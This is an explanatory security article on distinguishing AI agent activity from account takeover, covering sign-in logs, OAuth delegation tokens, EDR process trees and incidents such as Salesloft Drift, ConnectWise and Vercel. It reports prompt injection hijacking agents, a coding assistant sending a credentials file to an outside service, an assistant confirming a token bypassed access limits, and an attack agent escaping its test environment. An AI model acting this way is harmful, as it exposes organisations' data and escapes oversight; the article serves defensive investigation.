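# Telling an AI agent's activity apart from an account takeover

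## Five explanations for one burst of record access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as commands, database queries and web requests. Many companies now let agents work inside their business systems, often under the account of the employee who assigned the work. A sudden burst of reading under one person's account has long been a reason to suspect account takeover, in which someone uses a legitimate account, or a token issued to it, without being entitled to. An agent doing ordinary work can produce the same burst, which makes takeovers harder to identify.

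Suppose a sales analyst normally reads about 40 records a day in her company's customer database. One night, starting at 02:10, her account reads 4,000 records in 20 minutes. That is 200 a minute, and the total would usually take her a hundred working days. At first, the security team has only the database's log, which shows the account name, the times, the records read, and that every request succeeded.

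Five explanations fit those lines.

1. *Agent within its task.* The analyst asked an AI agent to check every contract due for renewal, the job takes 4,000 records, and the agent ran it overnight.
2. *Agent beyond its task.* She asked for a report on 60 customers, and the agent found no quick way to pick them out, so it read the whole region and filtered afterwards.
3. *Hijacked agent.* The agent began an honest job, came across text that an attacker had planted in a customer's message, and followed the instruction there to collect every record within reach.
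4. *Stolen account or token.* An outsider has the analyst's credentials and is copying the database, by hand or with an agent of his own.
5. *Insider misuse.* The analyst wants the customer list for her next job, and she runs the export herself or has an agent run it.

### The terms and the records

An access token is a string that a service issues after authentication. Anyone who presents it can call the service without signing in again, even if it was issued to someone else. Agents depend on tokens because nobody is at the keyboard at 02:10 to type a password.

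Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent then treats as an instruction. It works because a language model takes in the user's request and the documents as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between them. Insider threat covers harm from people with legitimate access, including careless people. Insider misuse is the narrower case in which an employee with legitimate access takes data for an improper purpose.

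Investigators can use several kinds of record. An audit log is a service's record of who did what to which data, and when. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on a computer that records processes, files and connections, and alerts on or blocks suspicious behaviour. A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of what an account, or a group of similar accounts, normally does; the analyst's 40 records a day is a crude one. If an agent was involved, there may also be an agent trace, which holds the instructions for one run, the material the agent read, its tool calls and their results.

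According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, people set an agent's goals, constraints and permissions. The agent then works towards the goal over time with limited oversight, adapting to what it finds and sometimes creating further agents for parts of the job. So the analyst may have approved a goal without approving, or imagining, the 4,000 reads that followed from it.

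### How far each explanation has happened

All five explanations are plausible, but the public evidence for them is uneven. An agent staying within its task seldom makes the news, but it probably causes most such alarms. Intezer's *When the whole company adopts AI* (2026), a security vendor's review of corporate alerts, classed 94.1% of the alerts set off by AI agents as noise and 0.02% as real attacks.

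Agents are known to go beyond their tasks. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a case, found by another vendor, NordLayer, in which no attacker was involved. An engineer told a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to one access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords and a token for the personnel system. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant collected all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read when they start, which often include passwords).

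Nobody has measured well how common such overreach is. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a survey by SailPoint, which sells identity security, in which 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 33% said that agents had accessed inappropriate data. These figures count respondents who recall at least one such event, so they don't measure the rate per agent or per night.

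Much of the evidence for the hijacked-agent explanation comes from demonstrations. Researchers at the security firm Radware found a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that analyses large amounts of information, that could have let an attacker take data from a user's Gmail account without the user clicking on anything. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* reports that OpenAI patched the flaw in September 2025 and that the researchers saw no sign of exploitation. Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom address the risk in joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance names doctored web-search results as one route for prompt injection, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and describes a "confused deputy" scenario, according to TechInformed. A confused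 deputy is a program with broad rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into using them on their behalf.

Stolen tokens have the longest record of real damage. In August 2025, intruders stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an AI chatbot provider, and used them against the business applications of more than 700 organisations, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. Cloudflare, one of the victims, said the credentials belonged to the chat agent's connection to Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Looking up which application made the requests would therefore have identified a legitimate AI product, even though a thief was reading the records.

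The pattern has recurred. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) warned brokerage firms that a June 2026 breach at Klue, a sales-intelligence service, had exposed customer data in the systems connected to it. HackerOne's *Security Advisory* confirmed that an outsider had copied HackerOne's sales records through Klue's authorised connection. At Vercel, a web-hosting company, at least one employee had granted an AI office tool every permission it requested so that agents could write emails and documents on the employee's behalf. CX Today's *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools* describes how an intruder reached Vercel's internal systems through that tool.

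There is no sharp line between insider misuse through an agent and overreach. In a second incident that TechRadar describes, a company's official connection kept an AI assistant out of certain internal pages. The employee asked whether a newly created token could provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. TechRadar says the employee may only have wanted convenience, but the log entries would look the same if the motive had been theft.

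### Why the first evidence coincides

When a request arrives, the database checks that the token is genuine and still valid, but it can't check which person or program sent the request. A request with the analyst's token therefore passes whether it comes from her, her agent or a thief.

Then the database checks permission. The analyst's role lets her read customer records, presumably because she never knows in advance which ones she will need. ARMO, a cloud-security vendor, points out that an agent's read access is the same whether it queries three rows a day or 24,000 in a minute. Unless someone has set a limit on volume, the four-thousandth read is permitted just as the first was. Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, written for the software company Splunk, notes that establishing identity (who or what acted) and authorisation (whether the act was permitted) doesn't settle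 whether anyone should have expected the act.

At 200 records a minute, nobody is opening and reading them one at a time. The speed is still consistent with an agent, a simple script, or a person who pressed an export button, and any of them could be acting for the analyst or against her company.

The time of access is no better at distinguishing the explanations. Exabeam's *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise* observes that legitimate agents run continuously and generate high volumes of activity, and overnight is a natural time for a long job. A thief may also work overnight to avoid the account's owner, or because it is daytime where the thief lives. A dishonest employee may choose the same hours because fewer people are around.

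The breadth of access is the most alarming feature of the log, but the innocent explanations also account for it. For example, an agent preparing a report on all renewals has to read every renewal record. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the FBI advises defenders to watch for bursts of automated requests and large data transfers, among other signs. Both are good reasons to start investigating, but a company that uses agents will see them on an ordinary working night. The overlap extends to activity on the computer itself, where Sophos found that harmless agents set off rules written to catch attackers.

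Of the five observations (a valid token, permitted reads, inhuman speed, a strange hour and a wide sweep), most reflect the single fact that the reading was automated. A program doing a large job unattended with a valid token will read a wide range of records faster than a person could, and it may well run at an odd hour. Counting the observations as five separate grounds for suspicion therefore overstates the evidence.

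### Intruders run agents too

Intruders can use automation too, so a company that has given its staff AI agents can't conclude that a burst probably came from one of them just because it was plainly the work of a machine.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* reported that, by Anthropic's account, Claude had done most of the work, and that only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The practice has since spread well beyond state espionage. On 13 November 2026 the FBI publicly warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents for penetration testing, meaning authorised, simulated attacks that reveal an organisation's weaknesses. The FBI said criminals had used it on real targets since at least August.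 According to Phillips (2026), some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and one campaign against South Korean financial institutions compromised the personal information of an estimated 67,000 people. The FBI also judged that the tool lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Capable automation therefore doesn't show that its owner is well resourced or legitimate.

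The closest real case to the analyst's happened at WorkOS, an American software company, where an outsider's AI agent read customer data in bulk from an internal sales application. The first confirmed access was on 25 October 2026. An employee noticed unusually heavy use on 30 October, after the bulk download had ended, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). The company's monitoring had not flagged the download.

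A security researcher then came forward. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the researcher had been evaluating ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated test environment, and that the contact with WorkOS was unintended. Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* reports that an independent forensic firm compared the times, requests and other traces supplied by the researcher with WorkOS's logs and found that they matched. No account of how the agent escaped has been published. The access was still unauthorized use of a credential, whatever the intent. WorkOS needed records from the agent's side to establish the cause, and a thief would not have volunteered them.

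Intruders' agents currently tend to be noisy. According to Help Net Security, they favour speed over stealth and leave forensic traces, though Google's researchers expect stealthier ones within three to six months. Much of the noise, however, comes from breaking in. In October 2026 a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state attacked customers of ConnectWise, a maker of IT-management software. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logons and no successes, while stolen application credentials got the agents more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, with no user sign-in at all. If the analyst's token leaked somewhere else, her company's log contains only successful requests, with no failed guesses before them.

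An intrusion can also be partly human and partly automated. Help Net Security reports that in another ARTEX campaign, a human operator steered the agents at key decision points. Whether a person or a machine did it is therefore a poor first question. Three other questions distinguish the explanations better.

| Explanation | Who held the credential? | Who set the goal? | Was the access permitted? |
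|---|---|---|---|
| Agent within its task | The agent, with the analyst's consent | The analyst | By the database, yes; by the task, yes |
| Agent beyond its task | The agent, with the analyst's consent | The analyst, though the agent chose to read more widely | By the database, yes; by the task, no |
| Hijacked agent | The agent, with the analyst's consent | An attacker, through planted text | By the database, yes; by the task, no |
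| Stolen account or token | An outsider, or his agent | The outsider | By the database, yes; by the company, never |
| Insider misuse | The analyst, or her agent | The analyst | By the database, yes; for that purpose, no |

The database responds the same way in all five cases, so its log of successful requests does little to help the security team tell them apart. A hijacked agent and a stolen token both serve an outsider's goal, but a legitimate program holds the credential in the first case and the outsider holds it in the second. The hardest cases to distinguish are an agent working within its task and an agent the analyst has directed to steal records, because in both the same program uses the same token and follows the same analyst's instructions.

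To trace how the credential was used, the investigators can check sign-in and token records, which can show where a token was used and which application it was issued to, and EDR data from the analyst's computer, which can show whether a program there sent the requests. The agent trace is the best evidence of who set the goal, because it contains both the analyst's instruction and any planted text the agent read. To determine whether the access was permitted, the investigators need to compare the audit log, which shows exactly which records the account read, with the task the analyst assigned. A behavioural baseline can show how unusual the reading was, but not whether anyone allowed it. These sources may not show the analyst's purpose, and the investigators may have to infer it from where the 4,000 records went next, or ask her.

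## Sign-ins and access tokens: whose identity the activity carries

A customer database usually relies on an identity provider, a service such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta that authenticates people and programs and issues their tokens. The identity provider's sign-in log records which account or application authenticated, when, from which network address and with what client software. It also records whether a person passed a second factor, such as a phone prompt. An investigator looking for the source of the analyst's 4,000 reads would naturally check this log after the database's own. How much it shows depends mostly on how the company connected its agents.

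### Four ways to connect an agent

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent use the analyst's own logged-in session. She signs in to the database in the morning, and the agent clicks and types in her browser or reuses the session cookie that keeps the browser logged in. The log shows one ordinary sign-in from her laptop and network address, with her second factor, and may show nothing at 02:10. It looks the same whether the agent is doing its job, overreaching or hijacked, or the analyst is copying the customer list herself. The log does help against an outsider who has only her password, because he has to sign in separately. An outsider who has copied her session cookie doesn't have to sign in, and only a change of network address partway through the session might expose him.

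The agent can instead hold a token that the analyst has delegated to it. The log then records the analyst as the user and the agent's application as the client. If the reads came through the database's ordinary web page, or through an application nobody recognises, the company's agent probably didn't make them. If they came through the agent's application, a thief with only the analyst's password probably didn't make them. But the agent could have been working properly, exceeding its task or following planted text, the analyst could have told it to steal, or a thief could have copied its token.

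Some agents sign in with an application credential and no user. An administrator approves the application once, and from then on it authenticates with its own secret or certificate. Microsoft calls an application's identity inside a customer's environment a service principal. The log shows only the application, so you can't tell from it which employee asked for the work, if any did. In the analyst's case, the database recorded the reads under her account, so an agent using only an application credential probably didn't make them. These sign-ins are easy to overlook because Entra keeps them in a separate log and doesn't forward them to a company's central monitoring system until someone turns that on.

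Finally, the agent can have its own account, called an agent identity, separate from that of the person it works for. The log can then show whether the analyst or an agent acted, and which agent it was. If the token names both the agent and the analyst, the log can also show whom the agent was working for.

| Arrangement | What the sign-in log shows | What it can separate | What still looks the same |
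|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drives the user's session | The analyst's normal sign-in | An outsider who signs in afresh from elsewhere | The agent (working properly, overreaching or hijacked), the analyst, and often a thief with her session cookie |
| Token delegated by the user | The analyst and the agent's application | Reads through the agent's application from reads by any other route | The agent in any of those states, the analyst directing it, a thief with its token |
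| Application credential, no user | The application alone | Use of the application from use of the analyst's account | Every requester the application serves, and a thief with its credential |
| Own agent identity | The agent, and the analyst if the token names both | One agent from another, and any agent from the analyst working by hand | The agent in any of those states, the analyst directing it, a thief with its credential |

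None of the four distinguishes an agent that is staying within its task from one that has gone beyond it. A sign-in happens before the agent starts reading, and the sign-in log entry doesn't include the task.

### How delegation works

OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, lets the analyst give an application limited rights without giving it her password.

1. The company registers the agent's application with the identity provider, which assigns it a client identifier.
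2. The application sends the analyst to the sign-in page. She enters her password, answers the second-factor prompt and approves a list of permissions, such as reading contracts.
3. The identity provider gives the application an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and usually a refresh token, which can last for weeks or months.
4. The agent presents the access token with each request to the database. When the access token expires, the application trades the refresh token for a new one, with nobody present.

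An entry at 02:10 may therefore record only the last of these steps. The analyst might have answered the prompt on her phone three weeks earlier, and that answer would still cover tonight's 4,000 reads. Her answer is evidence that she once approved the application, but not that she approved this job.

An ordinary delegated token names the analyst as its subject, and usually the client application too, but it has no standard way to say that one party is acting for another. OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, supplies one. The agent's application sends the identity provider two tokens, a subject token that represents the analyst and an actor token that represents the agent. The identity provider verifies both and checks that its policy lets this agent act for this person. It then returns a new token, whose contents might look like this:

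```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "analyst",
  "act": { "sub": "renewals-agent" },
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "contracts.read",
  "exp": 1794971400
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement the issuer vouches for with its digital signature. The subject (`sub`) is the analyst, whose rights apply. The actor (`act`) is the agent using those rights. The remaining claims give the issuer, the one service that should accept the token, the permission it carries, and its expiry in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, 03:10 UTC).

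RFC 8693 defines "impersonation" as the case where a token leaves the actor out. The agent then has the analyst's rights and can't be told apart from her in that setting. With delegation, the token names both. If the renewals agent hands part of the job to another agent, the outer `act` claim names the new agent and an `act` claim nested inside it names the renewals agent, so the token can record a whole chain. The standard requires services to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information.

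RFC 8693 makes the actor token optional, so an identity provider can follow the standard and still issue a token that names only the analyst. Even if the token names the actor, the name is of little use to investigators unless the database copies it into its audit log.

The larger limitation is that the token identifies the parties but doesn't include the instruction the agent was following. The token above would be the same whether the analyst asked for a renewals report, she asked for a copy of the customer list to take to a competitor, or the agent followed an instruction planted in a customer's email. A narrow `scope` can prevent some overreach, since a token limited to contracts won't open the personnel file, but it won't stop an agent from reading too many contracts.

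### Agent identities in 2026

The main identity vendors now have products for giving agents their own identities, though these products are still new. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, treats agents as a distinct kind of identity. A company creates them from a blueprint, a template that holds the settings and credentials for a family of agents. According to a post on Microsoft Tech Community, Microsoft's forum for customers and staff, each agent needs its own identity, rather than one borrowed from an employee, and a named human sponsor. The security team can contact the sponsor during an investigation.

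Agents built before Entra Agent ID often still run on ordinary service principals, which don't get the new protections until someone migrates them. These agents' sign-in logs look like those of a backup job or a payroll connector.

With Okta's Cross App Access, the company approves an agent's connections, so employees no longer click "allow" in each application. The company's identity provider decides which agent may connect to which application on whose behalf and issues the credential for that connection. This gives the security team one list of permitted connections to check against. But both the agent's application and the one it connects to must support the protocol, and an agent that an employee connects in some other way won't be on the list.

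The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing a demonstration project built on existing standards such as OAuth. The center asked industry how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and tie their actions back to people. A company can buy or build agent identities in 2026, but investigators can't assume that a given agent has one.

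### Why a stolen agent token passes as the agent

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, even when the token names the agent. If a thief copies the token shown above, the copy passes the database's checks, and the log lists the analyst as subject and the renewals agent as actor, although neither made the request. The `act` claim can then mislead an investigator, who may see the agent's name and stop looking for an intruder.

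Extensions to OAuth can tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that the caller must also prove it holds the key. This stops a thief from using a token found in a log file or a leaked database, but an attacker who controls the machine where the agent runs can usually make that machine use the key, and the resulting requests will look legitimate.

Instead of copying tokens, a thief can also add his own credential to a legitimate application. Microsoft (2025) described how Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, gained access to an application that a customer had already approved and added its own passwords to it. The group then signed in as that application and collected email through Microsoft's programming interface. The sign-in log records a trusted application presenting a valid credential, but the directory's change log contains evidence of the theft because it records the new password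 being added to an existing application.

Agent blueprints increase this risk. Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker who adds a credential to a compromised blueprint can authenticate as any agent created from it. This works in every tenant (an organisation's separate environment in Microsoft's cloud) where such agents exist. A compromised vendor blueprint could therefore expose agents at many customers at once, and the activity would appear in each customer's log under the correct agent.

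Attackers can also steal and use an application secret within minutes. In one intrusion Microsoft described, an attacker's AI agent went from searching the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets to taking data from Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords and keys, in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). With the secret, the attacker didn't need to fool an employee.

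### Testing the usual takeover signals

Security teams have long checked sign-in logs for four signs of account takeover: a new IP address, new client software, impossible travel and a missing second factor. All four are based on the assumption that the user is a person who works from a few places on a few devices. An agent hosted in someone else's cloud doesn't fit that assumption, though this affects some of the signs more than others.

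**New address.** Network addresses are grouped into blocks, often owned by a home internet provider or a hosting company. Huntress, which monitors small and mid-sized businesses for intrusions, notes in *Utilizing ASNs for Hunting & Response* that the type of owner may change an analyst's conclusion. A sign-in from a hosting company is odd for a salesperson but normal for a cloud-hosted agent. It would be odd for that agent to suddenly appear on a home connection.

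Intruders can choose either kind of address. Microsoft's account of its own breach by Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, describes how the group routed traffic through huge numbers of residential addresses that it shared with legitimate users. The addresses changed too fast for blocklists to work. The type of address is therefore weak evidence for or against a takeover. Defenders can still check whether an agent's requests came from the addresses that agent always uses. This check works well for a vendor with a short, fixed list of addresses and poorly for one whose agents run anywhere in a large public cloud.

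**New client software.** Programs usually identify themselves with a short text called the user agent string. Huntress' *BEC Threat Hunting* describes a sales employee who always signed in from Belgium, then appeared in Korea with the string of a Python toolkit for Microsoft's cloud. Huntress judged the sign-in malicious. The toolkit was a good clue for a human salesperson, but the same string would be unremarkable if the employee had just started using an agent, because agents are often Python programs. The string is also easy to fake. Microsoft found that intruders using ARTEX, the AI-driven attack framework, change both their addresses and their user agent strings, as Help Net Security reports. A familiar string is therefore almost no evidence that a sign-in is legitimate, though an unfamiliar one is still a reason to ask the agent's owner about it.

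**Impossible travel.** The usual rule compares two sign-ins and computes how fast a person would have to travel to make both. Suppose the analyst uses her laptop in Chicago at 02:00 and her agent refreshes its token from a data centre in Frankfurt, about 7,000 kilometres away, at 02:10. The rule computes a speed of 42,000 kilometres an hour and raises an alert, but the alert isn't evidence of theft, because two different programs were in the two places. A company with many cloud-hosted agents will get this result every day unless it applies the rule separately to each application. The rule has some value when applied to the agent's application alone, because one agent appearing in two distant data centres within minutes might mean that somebody has copied its token, though it might also mean that the vendor runs two servers.

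A missing second-factor prompt is normal for agents, because neither a token refresh nor an application's own sign-in involves one. It is a serious sign when the log shows that a person's password was submitted directly. In June 2026 attackers made 81 million login attempts against Microsoft 365 and compromised 78 accounts at 64 organisations, according to Huntress (2026). They used an outdated sign-in method in which a program submits the password itself, with no prompt. Of 23 businesses hit on 22 June, 15 had turned on a second factor but configured it wrongly. Investigators should therefore check the type of sign-in before treating a missing prompt as evidence.

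A completed second-factor prompt doesn't rule out a takeover either. Microsoft (2026) traced a wide theft of cloud data by a group it calls Storm-2949 to one compromised identity. The victim had approved the second-factor prompts, according to VPN Central's *Storm-2949 abused Microsoft Entra ID accounts*. The attacker then reset the password, removed the victim's authentication methods and registered an authenticator app on his own device, so he could answer every later prompt himself. He explored the organisation's directory with Python scripts, which would have looked much like an agent at work. A second factor registered the day before a burst of reading is far more suspicious than a missing one.

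For the analyst's account, then, it helps to compare the reads with the agent's own history. The team can check whether the reads came through the application she approved, from the addresses that application normally uses, and with a credential that existed last week. If all three are true, a thief could still be responsible, but he would have to be working from inside the agent's usual environment or a convincing imitation of it.

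### Salesloft Drift

The August 2025 thefts from users of Salesloft Drift show what a stolen agent token looks like to the victim. Drift, a chat agent, held an OAuth token for each customer's Salesforce environment so that it could pass sales leads and conversations from the customer's website to Salesforce. Salesloft later investigated and found that an intruder had been in its GitHub account between March and June 2025, and had then reached Drift's cloud environment and taken customers' tokens.

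*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) dates the use of those tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruders ran queries that counted the accounts, users and support cases in a customer's environment. They also exported large volumes of data, which they searched for more secrets, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords. They deleted their query jobs, but the event logs remained, and Google advised victims to search them.

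According to Cloudflare's account, the intruder entered its Salesforce environment with Drift's credential on 12 August. Over the next few days he listed the types of record, studied how support cases were structured and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August he moved to a new address and ran a single bulk export, which copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Then he deleted the job. Cloudflare learned of the problem from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. It later found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, where customers and staff had pasted them, and replaced them all.

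The log named Drift, a legitimate application, throughout, but the address and client software did not match Drift's. Google published lists of both after the event, which helped other customers search for them. On 12 August, an employee who saw Drift sign in from an unfamiliar cloud address would have needed to know which addresses Drift normally used, and few companies keep such a list for every tool they connect.

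Okta had such a list and enforced it, so its Salesforce environment accepted Drift's connection only from approved addresses. When the intruder tried Okta's token from another address, Salesforce refused it, although the token was valid. The source address is a weak signal for investigators, but enforcing the list made it a strong barrier. The barrier requires the vendor to have stable addresses, and it wouldn't have stopped an intruder who sent requests from Drift's own servers.

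Thieves repeated the method against Klue, the sales-intelligence service, in June 2026. TechNadu's *Klue Supply Chain Breach* reports that they pushed a code update into Klue's system that harvested the tokens customers used to connect Klue to their own platforms. They got in with a credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype and never switched off. Huntress, a firm that hunts intruders in other companies' logs, was among the victims and lost Salesforce records through its Klue connection.

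### ConnectWise

The October 2026 attack on ConnectWise customers involved credentials that belonged to an application rather than a user. The company's Cloud Backup product copies customers' email, files and chats, using broad Microsoft 365 permissions granted by an administrator at each customer. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains, citing Huntress, that one credential let its holder sign in as the backup service to every organisation that had granted the application access.

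Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October. According to Exame's *Hackers ligados à China usam IA em ataque global via Connect Wise* (2026), Sophos saw the same activity as a stream of automated token requests in the backup application's name, which needed neither an employee's password nor a second-factor prompt. Some targets no longer subscribed to the backup service but had never withdrawn its permission.

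Microsoft's post of 21 October named the China-aligned group behind the attack as Storm-0940 and said that ARTEX had sped up the group's work. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the post, the group attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants. Its burst of more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes (over 50 a minute) used four application credentials and one range of addresses. Some reports give a figure of 2,900 a minute, but that counts failed password guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*.

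The strongest of several signs of the intrusion was the address the sign-ins came from. It belonged to a hosting company, whereas the backup application's legitimate traffic comes from private address space inside Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to a Huntress blog post quoted in ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. Someone had also used that address to try to guess passwords at four law firms on 13 and 14 October, which a legitimate backup service has no reason to do.

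The speed and the order were weaker clues. The sign-ins moved through customers in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, and Huntress inferred that a script was working through a target list. A genuine backup service might also work through its customers automatically, so the pattern is good evidence of automation but not of theft. The choice of targets was more telling. The intruders also tried 16 organisations in fields such as national security and trade policy. Most of these organisations didn't use ConnectWise products, so ConnectWise's own software would have had little reason to look for backups there. The attempts failed wherever the application wasn't installed.

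A single customer couldn't have seen most of these clues. It would have seen its trusted backup application sign in successfully, perhaps once. Only Microsoft and security firms that monitor many tenants could see the order and pace of the sign-ins and the attempts on unrelated organizations. The customer could have noticed the address, but only by checking the service principal log, because the default view of user sign-ins didn't include the event.

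Huntress later found sign-in activity in nearly 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successes, but reports disagree about where it came from. The statement in ITPro ties all of it to the hosting company's address. Help Net Security places it on Microsoft's internal cloud network and adds that Huntress hadn't established whether the same operator was behind it. If the activity came from inside Microsoft's cloud, where the backup application normally operates, a check for unfamiliar addresses would not have flagged it.

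In roughly 50 organisations, Huntress also saw other ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles, as an intruder might. The software signature matched ConnectWise's normal applications, so Huntress thought ConnectWise's own automation was the likelier cause, though ConnectWise hadn't confirmed it. But in one tenant, a ConnectWise application made itself a global administrator, the most powerful role in the environment. Within about five minutes it had added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other trusted applications, one of them Huntress's own security product. The role change could have been maintenance, but a ConnectWise product has no obvious reason to create a long-lived password for another company's software.

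Microsoft describes AI agents using the stolen credentials, while Huntress attributes the activity in the same sweep to a script. Both could be right, because an agent can write a script and run it. The sign-in log can't show whether an agent or a simple script was signing in, or what the intruders took. Huntress found no sign that anyone had touched files or mailboxes in the two tenants it examined closely, but Exame notes that the available records don't capture every read.

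The technique isn't peculiar to one group. Microsoft has since described agent-driven attacks by another group, Storm-3168, that also relied on compromised service principals.

### Vercel and Context.ai

In the April 2026 break-in at Vercel, the attacker moved from an agent's access to a person's account. The attacker first compromised Context.ai, the maker of an AI office tool to which a Vercel employee had granted full permissions. According to Vercel's security bulletin, the attacker used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account. From there the attacker reached some of Vercel's internal environments and read stored settings that Vercel hadn't marked as sensitive.

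An investigator who started with the employee's account would have seen the employee apparently looking around internal systems, which resembles insider misuse. To find the explanation, the investigator would have had to check which outside applications the employee had connected. Vercel published the client identifier of Context.ai's application so that other companies could search their own Google Workspace records for it. A company that found it would know that an employee had granted the tool access and that the token might have been stolen, even if every sign-in under its employees' names looked normal.

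## Endpoint detection: what the device can show

The sign-in log can show which application's token was used for the 4,000 reads, but often not whether the program that used it was running on the analyst's laptop. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) often can show that. Companies install EDR mainly to catch malware and intruders, and AI agents now set off some rules that were written before those agents existed.

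### From an event to an alert

EDR begins with a sensor, a program that runs with high privileges and that the operating system notifies of certain events. (Vendors often call the sensor an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI agents.) When a program starts, the sensor records its name, its publisher's signature, the account it runs under, the command that launched it, and the program that started it. It also records network connections, newly written files, and changes to settings such as the list of programs that start at login. Programs read too many files for sensors to log every read, so sensors usually focus on sensitive places, such as the store where a browser keeps saved passwords.

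The sensor sends these events to a central server, which builds a process tree by linking each process (a running copy of a program) to the one that started it. Rules then flag suspicious patterns in the events and the tree. One rule might match a single event, such as a script decrypting saved passwords, while another might match a process only if it has a particular ancestor, such as a command shell started by a word processor. Many products also use a file's reputation, meaning how widespread the file is and whether anyone has linked it to attacks.

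The result of a match depends on the rule. A blocking rule stops the action immediately, usually before anyone has looked at it. Other rules raise an alert for a person to review. A silent rule only records the match, which may be useful if something worse happens on the same computer later.

If the burst came from the analyst's laptop, the EDR record should show a process connecting to the customer database at about 02:10, as well as what started that process and under which account. Because the connection is encrypted, the sensor normally can't capture which customer records the database returned. It may log the process writing a large file afterwards or connecting to a file-sharing site, and either would be a good lead.

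### One file, three process trees

Suppose a file on the analyst's laptop contains her token for the customer database. Here are three ways a program might come to open the file.

```
A person
desktop
└── text editor              opens the token file

A coding agent
desktop
└── terminal
    └── coding agent
        └── PowerShell       opens the token file

Malware
desktop
└── email program
    └── word processor
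        └── PowerShell       opens the token file
```

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software. It does much of its work by starting shells, which are programs that carry out text commands, such as the PowerShell shell built into Windows. The agent's tree and the malware's tree end with the same program opening the same file under the same account, so the investigator has to look further up to tell them apart. A coding agent starts PowerShell routinely, but a word processor has little ordinary reason to, so a tree in which a word processor starts it suggests a malicious attachment.

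But a process tree records which program started which, not why. The tree above would be identical if the coding agent had gone looking for the token because it read a planted instruction on a web page, or because the analyst told it to fetch the token so that she could copy the customer list. Agent activity and malware can also appear in the same tree. If the agent installs a software package with malicious code inside, the malware runs as a descendant of the agent.

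The process tree is good at exposing malware that reached the device independently of the agent, but much weaker at distinguishing an agent doing its assigned task from a hijacked one.

### A week of alerts from AI agents

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined seven days of data from Windows computers in June 2026 for matches, or hits, on rules meant for attackers. It included only hits from processes that AI agents had started. Sophos sorted these using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose. It measured each group by the number of different machines affected, so one agent repeatedly retrying a blocked command shouldn't have distorted the results.

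Of the hits on blocking rules, 56.2% were for credential access (getting at passwords, keys or tokens) and 28.8% were for execution (running code in suspicious ways). Another 4.1% came from a protective mode that Sophos turns on when a device seems to be under attack. In every such case that Sophos examined, the agent had tried to run a little-known program, and none of the programs appeared malicious.

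The silent rules gave a different mix. Evasion, or ways of avoiding detection, accounted for 38.5%. Command-and-control, the traffic between an intruder and a compromised machine, accounted for 34.0%, and execution for 11.1%. Sophos attributes the pattern to agents making network calls, starting further processes and writing commands in styles that attackers also use.

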